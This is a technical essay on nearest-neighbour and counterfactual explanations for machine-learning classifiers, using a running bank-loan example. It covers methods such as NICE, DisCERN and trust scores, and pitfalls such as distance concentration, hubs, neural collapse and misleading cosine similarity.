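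On Q and C, NICE with the sparsity reward swaps housing first and stops after that one change. With the proximity reward, it swaps income first. NICE divides numeric differences by the range, as Gower did, so the income swap adds only 1/35 to the distance and its reward is 0.01 ÷ (1/35) = 0.35, while the reward for the housing swap is 0.18 ÷ 1 = 0.18. After the income swap the model still predicts refusal, so NICE swaps housing too, and the resulting case is identical to C. Choosing the best swap at each step has produced a case that is further from Q, and differs from it in more features, than the case with only C's housing. This seems to be uncommon in practice, since Brughmans and colleagues found that the two rewards often lead to the same explanation.

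They tested NICE on 40 two-class tabular datasets. For each dataset, they trained a neural network and a random forest and explained 200 predictions from each. They compared four versions of NICE, including one that returns the unmodified neighbour, with six other methods. Two of the six, DiCE and CFproto, use optimisation, repeatedly adjusting an artificial input to reduce a penalty for the wrong prediction and for distance from the query. Ranks run from 1 (best) to 10, and all figures except those in the last column are for the neural networks.

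| Method | Queries explained | Sparsity rank | Plausibility rank | Holds for the other model | Time, neural network | Time, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, unmodified neighbour | 100% | 5.17 | 3.10 | 94% | 0.004 s | 0.06 s |
| NICE, sparsity | 100% | 1.42 | 4.07 | 68% | 0.015 s | 0.6 s |
| NICE, plausibility | 100% | 3.33 | 3.27 | 81% | 0.08 s | 2 s |
| DiCE | 70% | 3.67 | 6.61 | 55% | 131 s | 34 min |
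| CFproto | 77% | 5.35 | 5.86 | 44% | 19 s | 13 min |

The speed gap is exaggerated for neural networks, because Brughmans and colleagues ran DiCE and CFproto without the model's gradients to match the other methods. Both would run faster with gradients. This mostly doesn't apply to random forests, whose scores change in jumps and so have no useful gradients. The ranks also mix quality with reliability, because a method that found no explanation for a query was ranked last for that query.

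The column on the other model gives the share of explanations for the neural network that would also get the desired prediction from the random forest trained on the same data. Swapping lowered this share from 94% for unmodified neighbours to 68% for the sparsity version. Swapping stops as soon as the prediction changes, which can leave the case only just across the boundary, where another model may well disagree. If the bank expects to replace its model next year, an applicant who plans to act on the explanation may be better off with B's actual file than with the smallest change that works on the current model.

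Keane and Smyth's method of reusing known good pairs did much worse here than in their own tests. Brughmans and colleagues' own implementation of it explained 63% of the neural networks' predictions and 48% of the random forests'. A limit of two changed features is evidently too strict for many datasets.

#### DisCERN

*DisCERN* (Wiratunga, Wijekoon and colleagues, 2021) also copies values from the nearest unlike neighbour, but in an order fixed in advance. It first scores the features with SHAP or with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions around an instance. It then copies the neighbour's values in order of importance until the prediction changes. If ten features differ, the copying needs at most ten runs of the model, though the scoring takes many more.

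One evaluation compared DisCERN with DiCE and with copying feature values in random order, using a random forest on five datasets. The order made little difference on a blood alcohol dataset with five features, where copying in random order changed 2.16 features on average and the best DisCERN version changed 2.11. On a loan dataset with 77 features, copying in random order changed about 22 features and the best DisCERN version changed 5.5.

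DiCE changed fewer features on those loans, 2.6 on average, but it changed each one by much more. On a scale where 1 is a feature's full range, its average change was 0.78 per feature, compared with 0.07 for the best DisCERN version. Multiplying the number of changes by their size gives a total of about 2.0 for DiCE and 0.4 for DisCERN. An applicant might still prefer one large change to five small ones, especially if some of the five are out of her control.

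One of the datasets recorded how often 74 students opened each of 95 learning resources, and the model predicted whether they would get a high grade. The advice drawn from the contrasts was to open certain materials more often. Wiratunga and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between opening materials and grades need not be causal. Swapping a feature shows what would change the prediction, but opening more files may not improve the student's actual grade.

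Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2022), in *How close is too close?*, replaced SHAP and LIME with integrated gradients. This method takes evenly spaced points on the line between a baseline and the query, and adds up how sensitive the score is to each feature at those points. It then multiplies the total by the difference in that feature:

wᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the sum of ∂F/∂xᵢ over the points on the line,

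where x is the query and x′ the baseline. The usual baseline for an image is all zeros. Wijekoon and colleagues use the nearest unlike neighbour, so a feature on which the two cases agree gets a weight of zero, and the rest get weights according to how much they moved the score between these two cases. This is a better match for the task than general importance, and it led to fewer changed features than LIME or SHAP did. However, it requires a model with gradients, which rules out tree ensembles.

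The program can also find the point on the line closest to the query that still gets the other prediction, then combine that point's numeric values with the neighbour's categories. This is similar to bisection, but checking the whole line makes the program less likely to miss an early crossing. Starting the swaps from this closer case made each change smaller but required more changes.

In a comparison by its designers, DisCERN explained every query on all five datasets and had the smallest total change on four. NICE explained between 82% and 98% of queries. This seems inconsistent with its design, which guarantees an answer, and with the 100% that Brughmans and colleagues measured. A difference in version or settings may explain the discrepancy. Each method did best in its own designers' test, so a bank choosing between them should try both on its own data.

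### The trust score

The trust score makes the same comparison of distances that Dasarathy used to estimate confidence. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, define it as

trust score = (distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one) ÷ (distance to the predicted class).

The distance to a class is the distance to its nearest training instance. A score above 1 means the query is closer to the class the model predicted than to any other. A score below 1 is a warning, because a nearest-neighbour classifier would have predicted a different class.

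The nearest refused applicant to Q is A at 0.45, and the nearest approved one is C at 0.6. If every applicant's label matches the bank's decision, the trust score is 0.6 / 0.45 = 1.33, which gives the refusal mild support. But the labels may differ from the decisions. If A repaid her loan and C did not, C is the nearest applicant in the class the model predicted for Q and A is the nearest in the other class, so the score falls to 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75. The trust score therefore measures how well the model's boundary agrees with the recorded outcomes around the query, not how far away the boundary is.

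A single mislabelled or unusual applicant could distort the ratio, so Jiang and colleagues filter each class first. They measure the distance from each training instance to its tenth-nearest neighbour in the same class. They then drop a chosen fraction of the class, starting with the instances that have the largest distances, since these lie in its sparsest parts.

The trust score was tested on five small tabular datasets with neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. Predictions were ranked by trust score and separately by the model's own confidence, then checked to see how many of the top-ranked ones were right and how many of the bottom-ranked ones were wrong. The trust score did better on both counts across the datasets and models. Its advantage shrank as a network trained for longer and became more accurate.

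The results for images were much weaker. On handwritten digits, house numbers and the CIFAR-10 photographs, the trust score gave little or no improvement over the model's confidence, even when distance was measured in the hidden layers. The paper describes the result on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, as essentially negative. The trust score is worth calculating for a loan model with a dozen features, since it takes little compute, but there is little reason to prefer it to the model's confidence for an image classifier.

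Jiang and colleagues also prove that, with enough data and well-behaved classes, a sufficiently high score means the model probably agrees with the best possible classifier. This doesn't guarantee that the prediction is correct, because even the best possible classifier is often wrong where the classes overlap.

A later method, NeighborAgg, combines the similarity of neighbours with the model's confidence. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) reports that, in an experiment on credit-card defaults, the method generally lowered the confidence in misclassified cases, most sharply in dense regions, where the neighbours provide more evidence.

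### Boundary distance and local data support

A query may be close to the boundary but far from the nearest real case on the other side. On the line from Q to B, the decision changes at a distance of 0.86 from Q, and B is another 0.54 beyond that point. If B were instead 5.4 beyond it, a small change to Q's file could still reverse the decision, but the changed file would not resemble that of anyone the bank had approved.

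Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, measure both distances in a model's representation space. Their models consist of a pretrained encoder, which turns an input into a representation, and a linear classifier on top. They calculate the distance to the boundary as |g| / ‖∇g‖, where g is the gap between the scores of the two most likely classes and ‖∇g‖ is the length of its gradient. For a linear classifier, this is the exact distance to the boundary between those two classes. They measure local data support by the distance to the 20th-nearest instance of the runner-up class, so that one stray instance can't make a region look well populated.

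They then ran the same search on every model. The search starts from a query's representation and takes a limited number of steps towards the runner-up class, within a fixed radius. They recorded how often the prediction changed. The data included simple shapes, handwritten digits, chest X-rays, film reviews, and film posters with plot summaries.

On the handwritten digits, two models whose accuracies differed by about one percentage point differed by 65 points in how often the search changed the prediction. For the pairs of models closest in accuracy on the other four datasets, the difference ranged from 15 to 53 points. Part of this may be an artefact of using the same search radius for every encoder. Encoders can produce representations on very different scales, so the same radius may be relatively much larger in one space than in another.

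The more convincing test keeps the encoder fixed and retrains only the linear classifier from different random starting points. With BERT, a language model, as the encoder for film reviews, accuracy stayed the same to two decimal places, while the search's success rate varied by 33 points. With one pair of encoders for posters and summaries, the success rate varied by 59 points and accuracy by 2. For one encoder on the X-rays, the success rate varied by only 6 points. The size of the search's steps is also proportional to the classifier's weights, so with small weights the search could run out of steps before it reached a nearby boundary. Gemou and colleagues found that changing the optimiser altered the ranking of the models very little, but changing the step size or the radius altered it more.

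If the bank retrains the last layer of its model, the smallest change that would get Q approved could be quite different, even if the model's accuracy stays the same. Last year's explanations may therefore no longer hold. The actual files of approved applicants are probably a steadier guide, since unmodified neighbours held up best under a change of model in the tests of NICE.

Gemou and colleagues also found that the two distances together predicted the outcome of the search better than boundary distance alone, and much better than accuracy or loss. Geometry almost guarantees that boundary distance helps, because a search with a fixed radius can't reach a boundary outside that radius. The contribution of local support is more interesting, and suggests that a designer should report both how far the switch is from the query and how far beyond it the nearest real cases lie.

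Gemou and colleagues also tried steering the search towards real instances. For an image of an 8, the ordinary search failed to change the prediction, while the steered one reached "3" and ended about half as far from the nearest real 3. Only a few chosen examples support this, and the steered search also used a different radius and step size, so the steering may not fully explain the improvement. A point in representation space also may not correspond to any possible image. They show the nearest real 3 to indicate roughly where the search ended, and they stress that this image is not itself the counterfactual.

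### Testing for discrimination

A woman who was refused a loan may suspect that the bank would have approved a man with the same file. A single similar man who got the loan is weak evidence, because the two may happen to lie on opposite sides of the boundary. In 2011, Luong, Ruggieri and Turini proposed a test that compares groups of neighbours, adapted from situation testing, a legal tool for proving discrimination.

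Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, describe the procedure. The program finds the k women most similar to the complainant and the k men most similar to her, using Gower's distance and leaving out gender. It then subtracts the share of men refused, p_t, from the share of women refused, p_c. A positive difference suggests discrimination, and a confidence interval shows whether it could easily be chance. With one-sided 95% confidence, the lower limit is

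(p_c − p_t) − 1.645 × √[(p_c(1 − p_c) + p_t(1 − p_t)) / k].

Suppose the bank refused 12 of the 15 nearest women and 6 of the 15 nearest men. The difference is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and the lower limit is about 0.13, so the result is statistically significant. With the same shares among five women and five men, the lower limit would be about −0.07, so the evidence would be too weak. Increasing k makes the estimate more precise but brings in people less like the complainant.

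Even a significant result is only a reason to investigate. Alvarez and Ruggieri call it potential discrimination, and the complainant would still have to argue the case in court. Someone who ran the test on 1,000 women at a fair bank would also expect roughly 50 significant results by chance.

They object to comparing the woman with men who have the same salary and savings. If women earn less because of discrimination elsewhere, a man with her salary isn't her true counterpart. Their version uses a causal model, a set of equations for how gender affects the other features, to estimate what her file would look like if she were a man. In their example, the bank refuses a woman with a salary of 35,000 and a balance of 7,048. The model estimates that as a man she would have a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. The program searches for men similar to that estimated man, but still compares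 the woman with women similar to herself.

In Alvarez and Ruggieri's experiments, this version found more cases of discrimination than the original. You would expect that if the men in the comparison are richer, so the higher count doesn't show that the new test is more accurate. The result depends on the equations, and Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that no data can establish which set is correct. They see the equations as a way for experts and affected people to state their assumptions openly. Someone who thinks the bank should be held responsible only for how it treats applicants with equal files will prefer the original test.

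Comparing groups can also reveal unequal treatment that comparing a single pair would miss. The model might refuse both the woman and her male counterpart, but also refuse all the women near her and approve many of the men near him. In that case, the equal treatment of the one pair was a coincidence. An earlier version of the paper, *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023), sketches a proof that this can happen when the decision boundary runs through one neighbourhood but not the other.

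### Near misses for descriptions of language-model features

Contrasting cases can also test a description of what happens inside a model. Language model researchers use "feature" to mean a pattern in the model's activations that switches on for certain texts. They often ask another language model to describe what those texts have in common, then test whether the description predicts which new texts will activate the feature. If the test texts that don't activate the feature are random, a much too broad description can still do well.

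*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the example of a feature that switches on at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covers every use of "stop" is too broad, but it scored highly on an earlier test. A text about a bus stop would expose the mistake, but random texts rarely do because few contain the word at all.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore uses two sets of inactive texts for each feature. One contains 50 random texts, and the other contains up to 50 harder texts that activate a similar feature. Two features count as similar if they have similar effects on the model's activations, so the harder texts may not resemble the ones that activate the original feature. Searching for an active text's nearest neighbours among the inactive texts would be a more direct way to find near misses like the bus stop.

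## When closeness in feature space misleads

All of these methods assume that the nearest reference instance resembles the query, but it can be a poor match even when every distance is calculated correctly. With many features, for example, the nearest instance may be hardly any closer than one picked at random.

### Nearly equal distances

Suppose each instance has d features, each drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For a single feature, the squared difference between two instances is 1/6 on average, with a variance of 7/180. Over d features, the squared L2 distance therefore averages d/6, with a variance of 7d/180. Taking the square root gives a distance of about √(d/6) and a standard deviation of about √(7/120), or 0.24, whatever d is.

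| Features | Typical distance | Standard deviation | Deviation as a share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.24 | 19% |
| 100 | 4.1 | 0.24 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 12.9 | 0.24 | 2% |

With 1,000 features and 10,000 reference instances, the nearest instance to a typical query would be about 12 away and the farthest about 13.8. The nearest neighbour would be only 7% closer than a random instance.

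As the number of features grows, a point's nearest and farthest neighbours can become almost equally distant, an effect called distance concentration. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved that this doesn't require the features to be independent. The ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest approaches 1 if the variance of the distances, each divided by the average distance, shrinks to zero as features are added. In their simulation with a million uniform random points, this ratio was about 10 million for one feature, about 10 for ten features and 4 for twenty.

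Distances often concentrate less in real data, because the features are correlated. Correlation helps when a few underlying quantities determine all the features. Beyer and colleagues generated instances with up to 100 features from two random numbers each, and the distances behaved as they do with one or two features. But in another of their datasets, each feature also had some randomness of its own, and the distances concentrated almost as fast as with independent features, even though every feature was correlated with every other.

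Clusters in the data also help when the query falls inside a tight one. The instances in that cluster are much closer than the rest, so the search finds the right cluster. The choice of one instance within it may still mean very little, and Beyer and colleagues argue that the search should return the whole cluster. If the query falls outside every cluster, even the choice of cluster can be unreliable.

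A designer can measure the problem by comparing the distance to the nearest neighbour with the distances to the rest of the reference set. Beyer and colleagues did this for about 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers summarising its colours. For 15% of queries, at least half the images were no more than three times as far away as the nearest one. That is much less contrast than you would expect in two or three dimensions, but far more than in the uniform example.

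If the data vary in only a few directions, compressing them to those directions removes much of the noise. Otherwise, the designer has to drop features or give them less weight. Approximate search needs particular care, because if most of the reference set is at most 10% farther away than the nearest neighbour, a search that tolerates a 10% error could return almost any example in it.

### Irrelevant and repeated features

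A feature that the model ignores still adds to an unweighted distance. Under the What-If Tool's L1 rule, A is 0.45 from applicant Q and E is 3.5. Suppose the bank adds 20 features that the model ignores, each independent and normally distributed. They add about 23 to each distance on average, but the amount varies from person to person. The difference between A's and E's amounts has a standard deviation of about 4.8, so E would be closer to Q than A is about a quarter of the time, or 39% of the time with 100 such features.

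To find features that affect the explanation but not the model's predictions, the designer can shuffle one column at a time among the applicants and check whether the neighbours change while the predictions stay the same. The designer can then leave those features out of the distance, or take the distance's feature weights from the model.

Repeated features cause a different error, because the distance counts the same information several times. Suppose the bank records annual income, monthly income and income tax, which rise and fall together. A's income differs from Q's by 0.2 standard deviations and C's by 0.1. With income counted three times, A's distance becomes 3 × 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.85, and C's becomes 3 × 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.8. C, who was approved, therefore replaces A, who was refused, as Q's nearest neighbour.

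A table of correlations between features will reveal most repeats, and the simplest remedy is to keep one column from each group. Another is whitening, which rotates the data into uncorrelated directions and divides each by its standard deviation. L2 distance on whitened data is called Mahalanobis distance. If two standardised features have a correlation of ρ and two applicants differ by δ on both, the squared distance is

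2δ² / (1 + ρ).

For uncorrelated features, this is 2δ², so both differences count in full. As ρ approaches 1, it falls to δ², the same as for a single feature.

Whitening can distort distances when two features are almost copies. If the bank rounds monthly income but not annual income, the two will disagree slightly, and whitening magnifies this rounding error until it counts as much as a real difference. Whitening also does not remove irrelevant features. For a loan table with twenty columns, removing obvious duplicates by hand is usually safer, while whitening is more practical for a hidden layer with hundreds of units.

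### Hubs

Some instances are neighbours of a very large number of queries. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, call them hubs. They define N_k(x) as the number of other instances that have x among their k nearest neighbours. N_k always averages k, so if a few instances appear on hundreds of neighbour lists, many others, called antihubs, must appear on very few or none.

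In one experiment, researchers generated 10,000 uniform random points and counted how many other points had each one among their five nearest neighbours. With three features, the counts looked like the result of chance. With 100 features, some points were among the five nearest neighbours of more than 100 others. Skewness is 0 for a symmetric distribution and grows as a long upper tail develops. For these counts, it rose from 0.12 with three features to 1.5 with 20 and 5.4 with 100.

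Hubs arise because some instances are closer to the centre of the data, and so closer on average to the other instances. Suppose there are 100 independent features, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average squared distance from an instance x to the others is ‖x‖² + 100, where ‖x‖ is the distance from x to the centre. Most instances are about 10 from the centre and so about 14.1 from the others. An instance only 8.6 from the centre is about 13.2 from the others. This difference of 0.9 is about one standard deviation of the distances from any one instance, which is enough to put the instance on many more nearest-neighbour lists. With three features, a query usually has many instances around it that are closer than one at the centre.

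The same thing happens in real data, mostly around the centres of clusters. Across 50 datasets, Radovanović and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between the number of features and the skewness of the counts. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they replaced the number of features with an estimate of how many independent directions the data vary in. A set of 2,000 film reviews described by 11,885 word features was among the strongest cases, with a skewness of 8.8. A set of handwritten digits with 216 features had a skewness of only 0.8, but this rose to 5.5 after they shuffled each feature separately to destroy the correlations. This is further evidence that correlated features reduce the problems of high dimensionality.

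If one file is a hub, hundreds of refused applicants might receive it as their most similar case. Each would see a plausible neighbour, and nobody would notice the repetition without comparing explanations. Antihubs are also a concern, because an unusual applicant's file may never be shown, even to someone for whom it would be the ideal precedent.

A designer can easily find hubs by counting how many neighbour lists each instance appears on. If each of 10,000 instances serves as a query and each list has five places, an instance appears on five lists on average. Without hubs, hardly any instance would appear on more than 15. The designer should also count over realistic queries, since the people who ask for explanations may differ from those in the training data.

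Changing the distance formula may not remove hubs. Radovanović and colleagues found them under L2 and several less common distances. Cosine removed them for normally distributed random data, because it ignores how far each instance is from the centre, but the film reviews had strong hubs under cosine. A better remedy is to accept an instance as a neighbour of Q only if Q is also one of its nearest neighbours, which is unlikely when the instance is a hub. Radovanović and colleagues also report that hubs don't arise if the program accepts every instance within a fixed distance instead of a fixed number of instances. Both rules will leave some queries without neighbours.

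### Collapsed classes in late layers

Something similar to distance concentration happens in the last hidden layer of a classifier. The final layer needs only enough information to separate the classes, so training tends to pull the representations of each class together. If training continues long after the network classifies every training image correctly, the representations within a class can almost coincide, which researchers call neural collapse.

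Suppose the penultimate layer has 512 units and the activations for different cats differ only by independent noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01 per unit. Two cats are then about 0.32 apart, give or take 3%, while the nearest dog might be 10 away. The search reliably returns a cat, but which of 5,000 cats it returns depends on tiny differences that have almost no effect on the class scores. Retraining the network from a different random start could change which cat the search returns.

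The error is hard to notice because the neighbour has the right class and looks reasonable. If the query shows a tabby on a sofa and the search happens to return another, a user may conclude that the sofa mattered. To test for collapse, the designer can train the network twice and count how many neighbours the two versions share. A quicker test is to compare the distance to the nearest neighbour with the average distance to other instances of the predicted class. If the two distances are almost the same, the choice of neighbour is close to arbitrary.

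An earlier layer usually preserves more of the differences within a class, which fits Hanawa and colleagues' results on subclasses. The designer could also show a varied sample from the class and tell the user that the network represents them almost identically. This is less specific than showing a single neighbour, but it doesn't suggest a resemblance that the network barely represents.

### Dimensions that dominate cosine similarity

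In some language models, a handful of dimensions largely determine the cosine similarity between any two words. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found them by splitting cosine into one term per dimension:

cos(u, v) = u₁v₁ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) + u₂v₂ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) + …

Researchers measured each dimension's average contribution to cosine similarity over 500,000 random pairs of words and word fragments from Wikipedia, using four models, including XLNet, with 768 dimensions per layer. In XLNet's final layer, one dimension had an average activation of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The square of 180 is 32,400, and the squares of the other 767 activations add up to about 460. This dimension therefore brings the cosine of almost any two words close to 1.

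A large constant value would do little harm if it raised every cosine by the same amount, because the ranking would stay the same. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also removed the dominant dimensions and checked whether the same pairs still counted as similar. In the eleventh layer of BERT, removing one of the 768 dimensions left a squared correlation of only 0.046 between the old and new similarities. In GPT-2's final layer, the squared correlation was 0.82 after removing one dimension and 0.23 after removing three. For Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, it stayed above 0.98 after removing five.

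They then set individual dimensions to zero and measured how much the models' word predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated cosine similarity did not affect the predictions to a matching degree, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. The dominant dimensions were strongly correlated with a word's position in the text and with punctuation. So two passages could be neighbours partly because the words compared stood at similar positions, even if this hardly affected the output.

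Standardising each dimension largely solved the problem and brought cosine closer to human judgements of word similarity. The four models date from 2018 and 2019, so these figures shouldn't be applied to current ones. But anyone using a newer model can calculate each dimension's average share of the cosine in a few lines of code. If one of several hundred dimensions accounts for half the cosine, the neighbours should be rechecked.

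The same cosine value can also reflect different degrees of similarity for different words. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) compared cosines from BERT with human judgements and found that cosine underestimates the similarity of frequent words, even after allowing for words with several meanings. A fixed cut-off of 0.8 could therefore reject good matches for common words while accepting weaker ones for rare words.

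### Cosine similarity and training choices

A more basic objection is that two models with identical predictions can give different cosine similarities. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied models that recommend items, such as films, by giving each user and each item a vector and predicting the user's interest in the item from the dot product of the two vectors.

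Suppose film F has the vector (1, 1), G has (1, 0) and H has (0, 1). F's cosine with each of the others is 0.71. If we double the first entry of every film's vector and halve the first entry of every user's, each dot product between a user and a film stays the same, so the model makes the same recommendations. But F's cosine is now 0.89 with G and 0.45 with H. Rescaling the second entries this way instead would swap these values, so F's nearest neighbour depends on a scaling that has no effect on any prediction.

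Training can fix this scaling or leave it open, depending on how it penalises large values. Steck and colleagues compare two common penalties, one of which applies to the product of the two sets of vectors and leaves the scaling free. In an extreme case, one of the equally good solutions gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. The other penalty applies to each set separately and gives a unique answer, though they note that nobody knows whether that answer gives the best measure of similarity. In simulated data with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, the item similarities varied widely with the penalty and the scaling.

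Their proofs cover only linear models. They did not test deep networks, but they expect them to have similar or worse problems because different layers can have different penalties.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applies the argument to classifiers. If the final layer multiplies a representation h by a weight matrix W, we can replace h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ for any invertible matrix D. The scores don't change, because WD⁻¹Dh = Wh, but the distances between representations do. Cain made this replacement in a small network for handwritten digits and another for the CIFAR-10 photographs, then compared each instance's ten nearest neighbours before and after. The Jaccard overlap between the two lists (the number of instances on both divided by the number on at least one) averaged 0.72 for both networks.

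Cain describes this as a change in roughly 28% of the neighbours, which is too high. Two lists of ten that share eight instances have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67, so an overlap of 0.72 means more than eight of the ten stayed the same. Cain also chose the matrix, and ordinary training might never produce that version of the network. The experiment shows that identical predictions don't guarantee identical neighbours, but it doesn't show that the neighbours in a normally trained network are arbitrary.

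Whitening is one way to fix the scale of the features, and Cain describes it as a standard choice of coordinates. Kenny and Keane's method also removes part of the problem by comparing contributions, where a unit's contribution is its activation times its connection weight. Multiplying the activation by 3 and dividing the weight by 3 leaves the contribution unchanged, so the neighbours stay the same. This no longer holds if the change of coordinates mixes units together.

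Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the proof by Steck and colleagues but argues that the problem comes from training with one measure and searching with another. If training forces every vector to have length 1, the model can't freely stretch one dimension, because that would change the vectors' lengths. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because any arbitrary stretching has already changed their directions. According to Bouhsine, many current embedding models, including CLIP and the sentence-transformers family, avoid the problem by normalising during training.

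The scaling objection to cosine mostly disappears for a dedicated embedding model that normalises during training. It still applies to the hidden layers of an ordinary classifier, which is a good reason to ask how a model was trained before using cosine. But Bouhsine's argument is mathematical, and a well-defined angle can still be a poor measure of what matters in an image.

### Images that CLIP confuses

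CLIP learned to match images with captions, and captions often leave out visual details. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) searched two large image collections for pairs that CLIP places close together although they look different. They kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, an image model trained without text.

People correctly answered 95.7% of 300 simple questions about the differences in 150 of these image pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The differences fell into nine groups, including direction, number, viewpoint and written text. Larger CLIP-type models, with up to 5 billion parameters, did better on colour and on the state of an object but still did poorly on the other seven.

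Tong and colleagues looked specifically for pairs that are close in one model's feature space but not in the other's, so these results don't show how often CLIP's nearest neighbours are wrong. The models they tested date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, the search is a useful test for any representation. A designer can run it with two encoders and look at the pairs that are close in only one of the two feature spaces.

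CLIP produces almost the same features for an image of a dog facing left and an image of a dog facing right, so the two images are close in its feature space. If a classifier uses CLIP to process images, it receives almost the same input for both, and their closeness reflects a real limitation of the classifier. If the classifier processes images in its own way and the designer uses CLIP only to find neighbours, the classifier may distinguish the two dogs easily, which would make the neighbour misleading.

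### Problems in the reference set

Even with a good distance measure, the nearest neighbours can be misleading if the stored instances are faulty. The simplest case is duplication. If the bank has stored A's file ten times, Q's ten nearest neighbours will all be A, and one refusal will look like ten precedents. Near-duplicates, such as successive frames of a video, also make agreement among neighbours look like stronger evidence than it is.

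The designer can list all pairs whose distance is zero or close to it and merge those that come from the same person or scene. But if ten different people have identical files and the bank refused all ten, the refusals are evidence of how the model treats such files, so the interface should show one file with the number of people it represents.

Wrong labels are harder to detect. When their network misclassified an iris, Bilgin and Gunestas ran it on the flower's 11 nearest neighbours in the training data. Most belonged to a different species, and the network classified them correctly. Bilgin and Gunestas concluded that the flower was an outlier or close to the boundary between two species, and their plots of the measurements supported this. But a flower with the wrong label would also be surrounded by correctly classified members of another species, so this pattern is a reason to check the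 flower's record as well as the model.

Wrong labels cause the most trouble when a method selects neighbours by label instead of by the model's prediction, because a mislabelled neighbour from the same class can then appear as a contrasting example. If the interface shows each neighbour's label and prediction, a disagreement between them may lead someone to find the mistake.

Nearest neighbours can mislead when the reference set lacks a group, even if every stored record is correct. Suppose the bank's reference set contains no self-employed applicants. A self-employed applicant who asks for an explanation will see an employee with a similar income, although the model may treat irregular earnings differently. If the distance includes employment status, the neighbour will be farther away than usual, as with the electric car in Chizzali's data, and comparing the nearest distances for different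 groups can reveal the problem. If the distance leaves out employment status, the employee may look like a close match, and only someone who knows the data can notice that the group is missing.

A nearest-neighbour search returns a result for every query, however unusual, because it picks the closest record even if that record is far away. Suppose a homeowner with an income of 150 thousand and a debt of 60 thousand applies to the bank. Her nearest neighbour in the loan table is D, who rents, earns 60 thousand and owes 12 thousand. They are 21.5 apart under the What-If Tool's rule, whereas each of the six applicants in the table has a neighbour within 2.9. An interface that shows only D's file, under the heading "most similar applicant", would hide how different the two are.

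### Checks before showing a neighbour

Most users can't interpret a raw distance such as 0.45 or 21.5. Following a suggestion by Beyer and colleagues, the designer can report the nearest distance divided by the average distance to the reference set. A ratio near 1 means that the nearest instance is hardly closer than average. The ratio for Q is 0.45 / 1.59 = 0.28, so A is much closer than the average applicant, but it is 0.91 for the new homeowner and 0.93 for the random data with 1,000 features.

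The ratio doesn't show whether the query is unusual. To check this, the program can calculate in advance the distance from each stored instance to its own nearest neighbour, then compare the query's nearest distance with those distances. It could then show the user, for example, that 90% of past applicants had a closer match than she does.

To check how much the neighbours depend on the distance measure, the designer can find ten with the chosen measure and ten with a reasonable alternative, such as L2 instead of L1, whitened instead of raw activations, or an earlier layer, and then compute Cain's Jaccard overlap between the two lists. If the lists share eight of ten instances, the choice hardly matters. If they share only one, the designer needs a reason to prefer one measure and should tell users that the other gives different cases. Two measures that both leave out employment status will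 make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't prove that the neighbours are good.

The program can count how often it shows each instance. When one appears far more often than expected by chance, someone should look at its file. It may be an ordinary case that resembles many applicants, or it may keep appearing only because it is near the centre of the feature space. Requiring neighbours to be mutual is a quick way to tell, because only a few of the many queries that return a central instance will be among its own nearest neighbours.

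**The bank should be able to answer "no close case".** It could set the cut-off at the distance within which 95% of stored applicants have a neighbour. About 5% of ordinary applicants would then get no neighbour, along with most of the very unusual ones. Contrastive neighbours need a separate cut-off, because the nearest case with a different prediction is usually farther away. When no stored case is close enough, the bank can say so and offer another kind of explanation, such as a generated counterfactual. It should also record who receives this answer. If self-employed applicants get it much more often than employees, the reference set probably contains too few self-employed applicants.

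## Whether the neighbours show how the model decided

A neighbour can pass all of these checks and still have played no part in computing the prediction. A trained network computes its output from only the query and its own parameters. If the bank deleted every stored file after training, the model would still score Q at 0.42 and refuse her. The files shaped the parameters during training, but a separate program finds A's file afterwards. That program could find a plausible neighbour for almost any model.

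### Dodge's objection

In *Position*, Dodge (2022) argues that designers should not explain predictions with similar cases unless the model is a nearest-neighbour classifier or something like one. He calls an explanation sound if everything in it is true of the model. If a bank refuses an applicant and she is shown the file of another refused applicant, this suggests that the bank refused her because of cases like that one. That is false if the model is a neural network, however similar the two files are.

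He adds that these explanations can contradict the predictions they are meant to support. In an earlier study, he and his colleagues generated explanations for a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Each explanation gave the number of people in the training data with the same features as the defendant and the share of them who had reoffended. In 16% of test cases, fewer than half of those people had the outcome the model predicted.

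Dodge also distrusts distance as a measure of similarity, because a step of a given size may reverse the decision near the boundary and change nothing far from it. The recorded features are incomplete too. An insurer's file on someone's driving history may leave out their attitude to risk, so two drivers with similar files can be very different people. A few similar refusals don't prove a general rule or show that the refusal being explained was justified.

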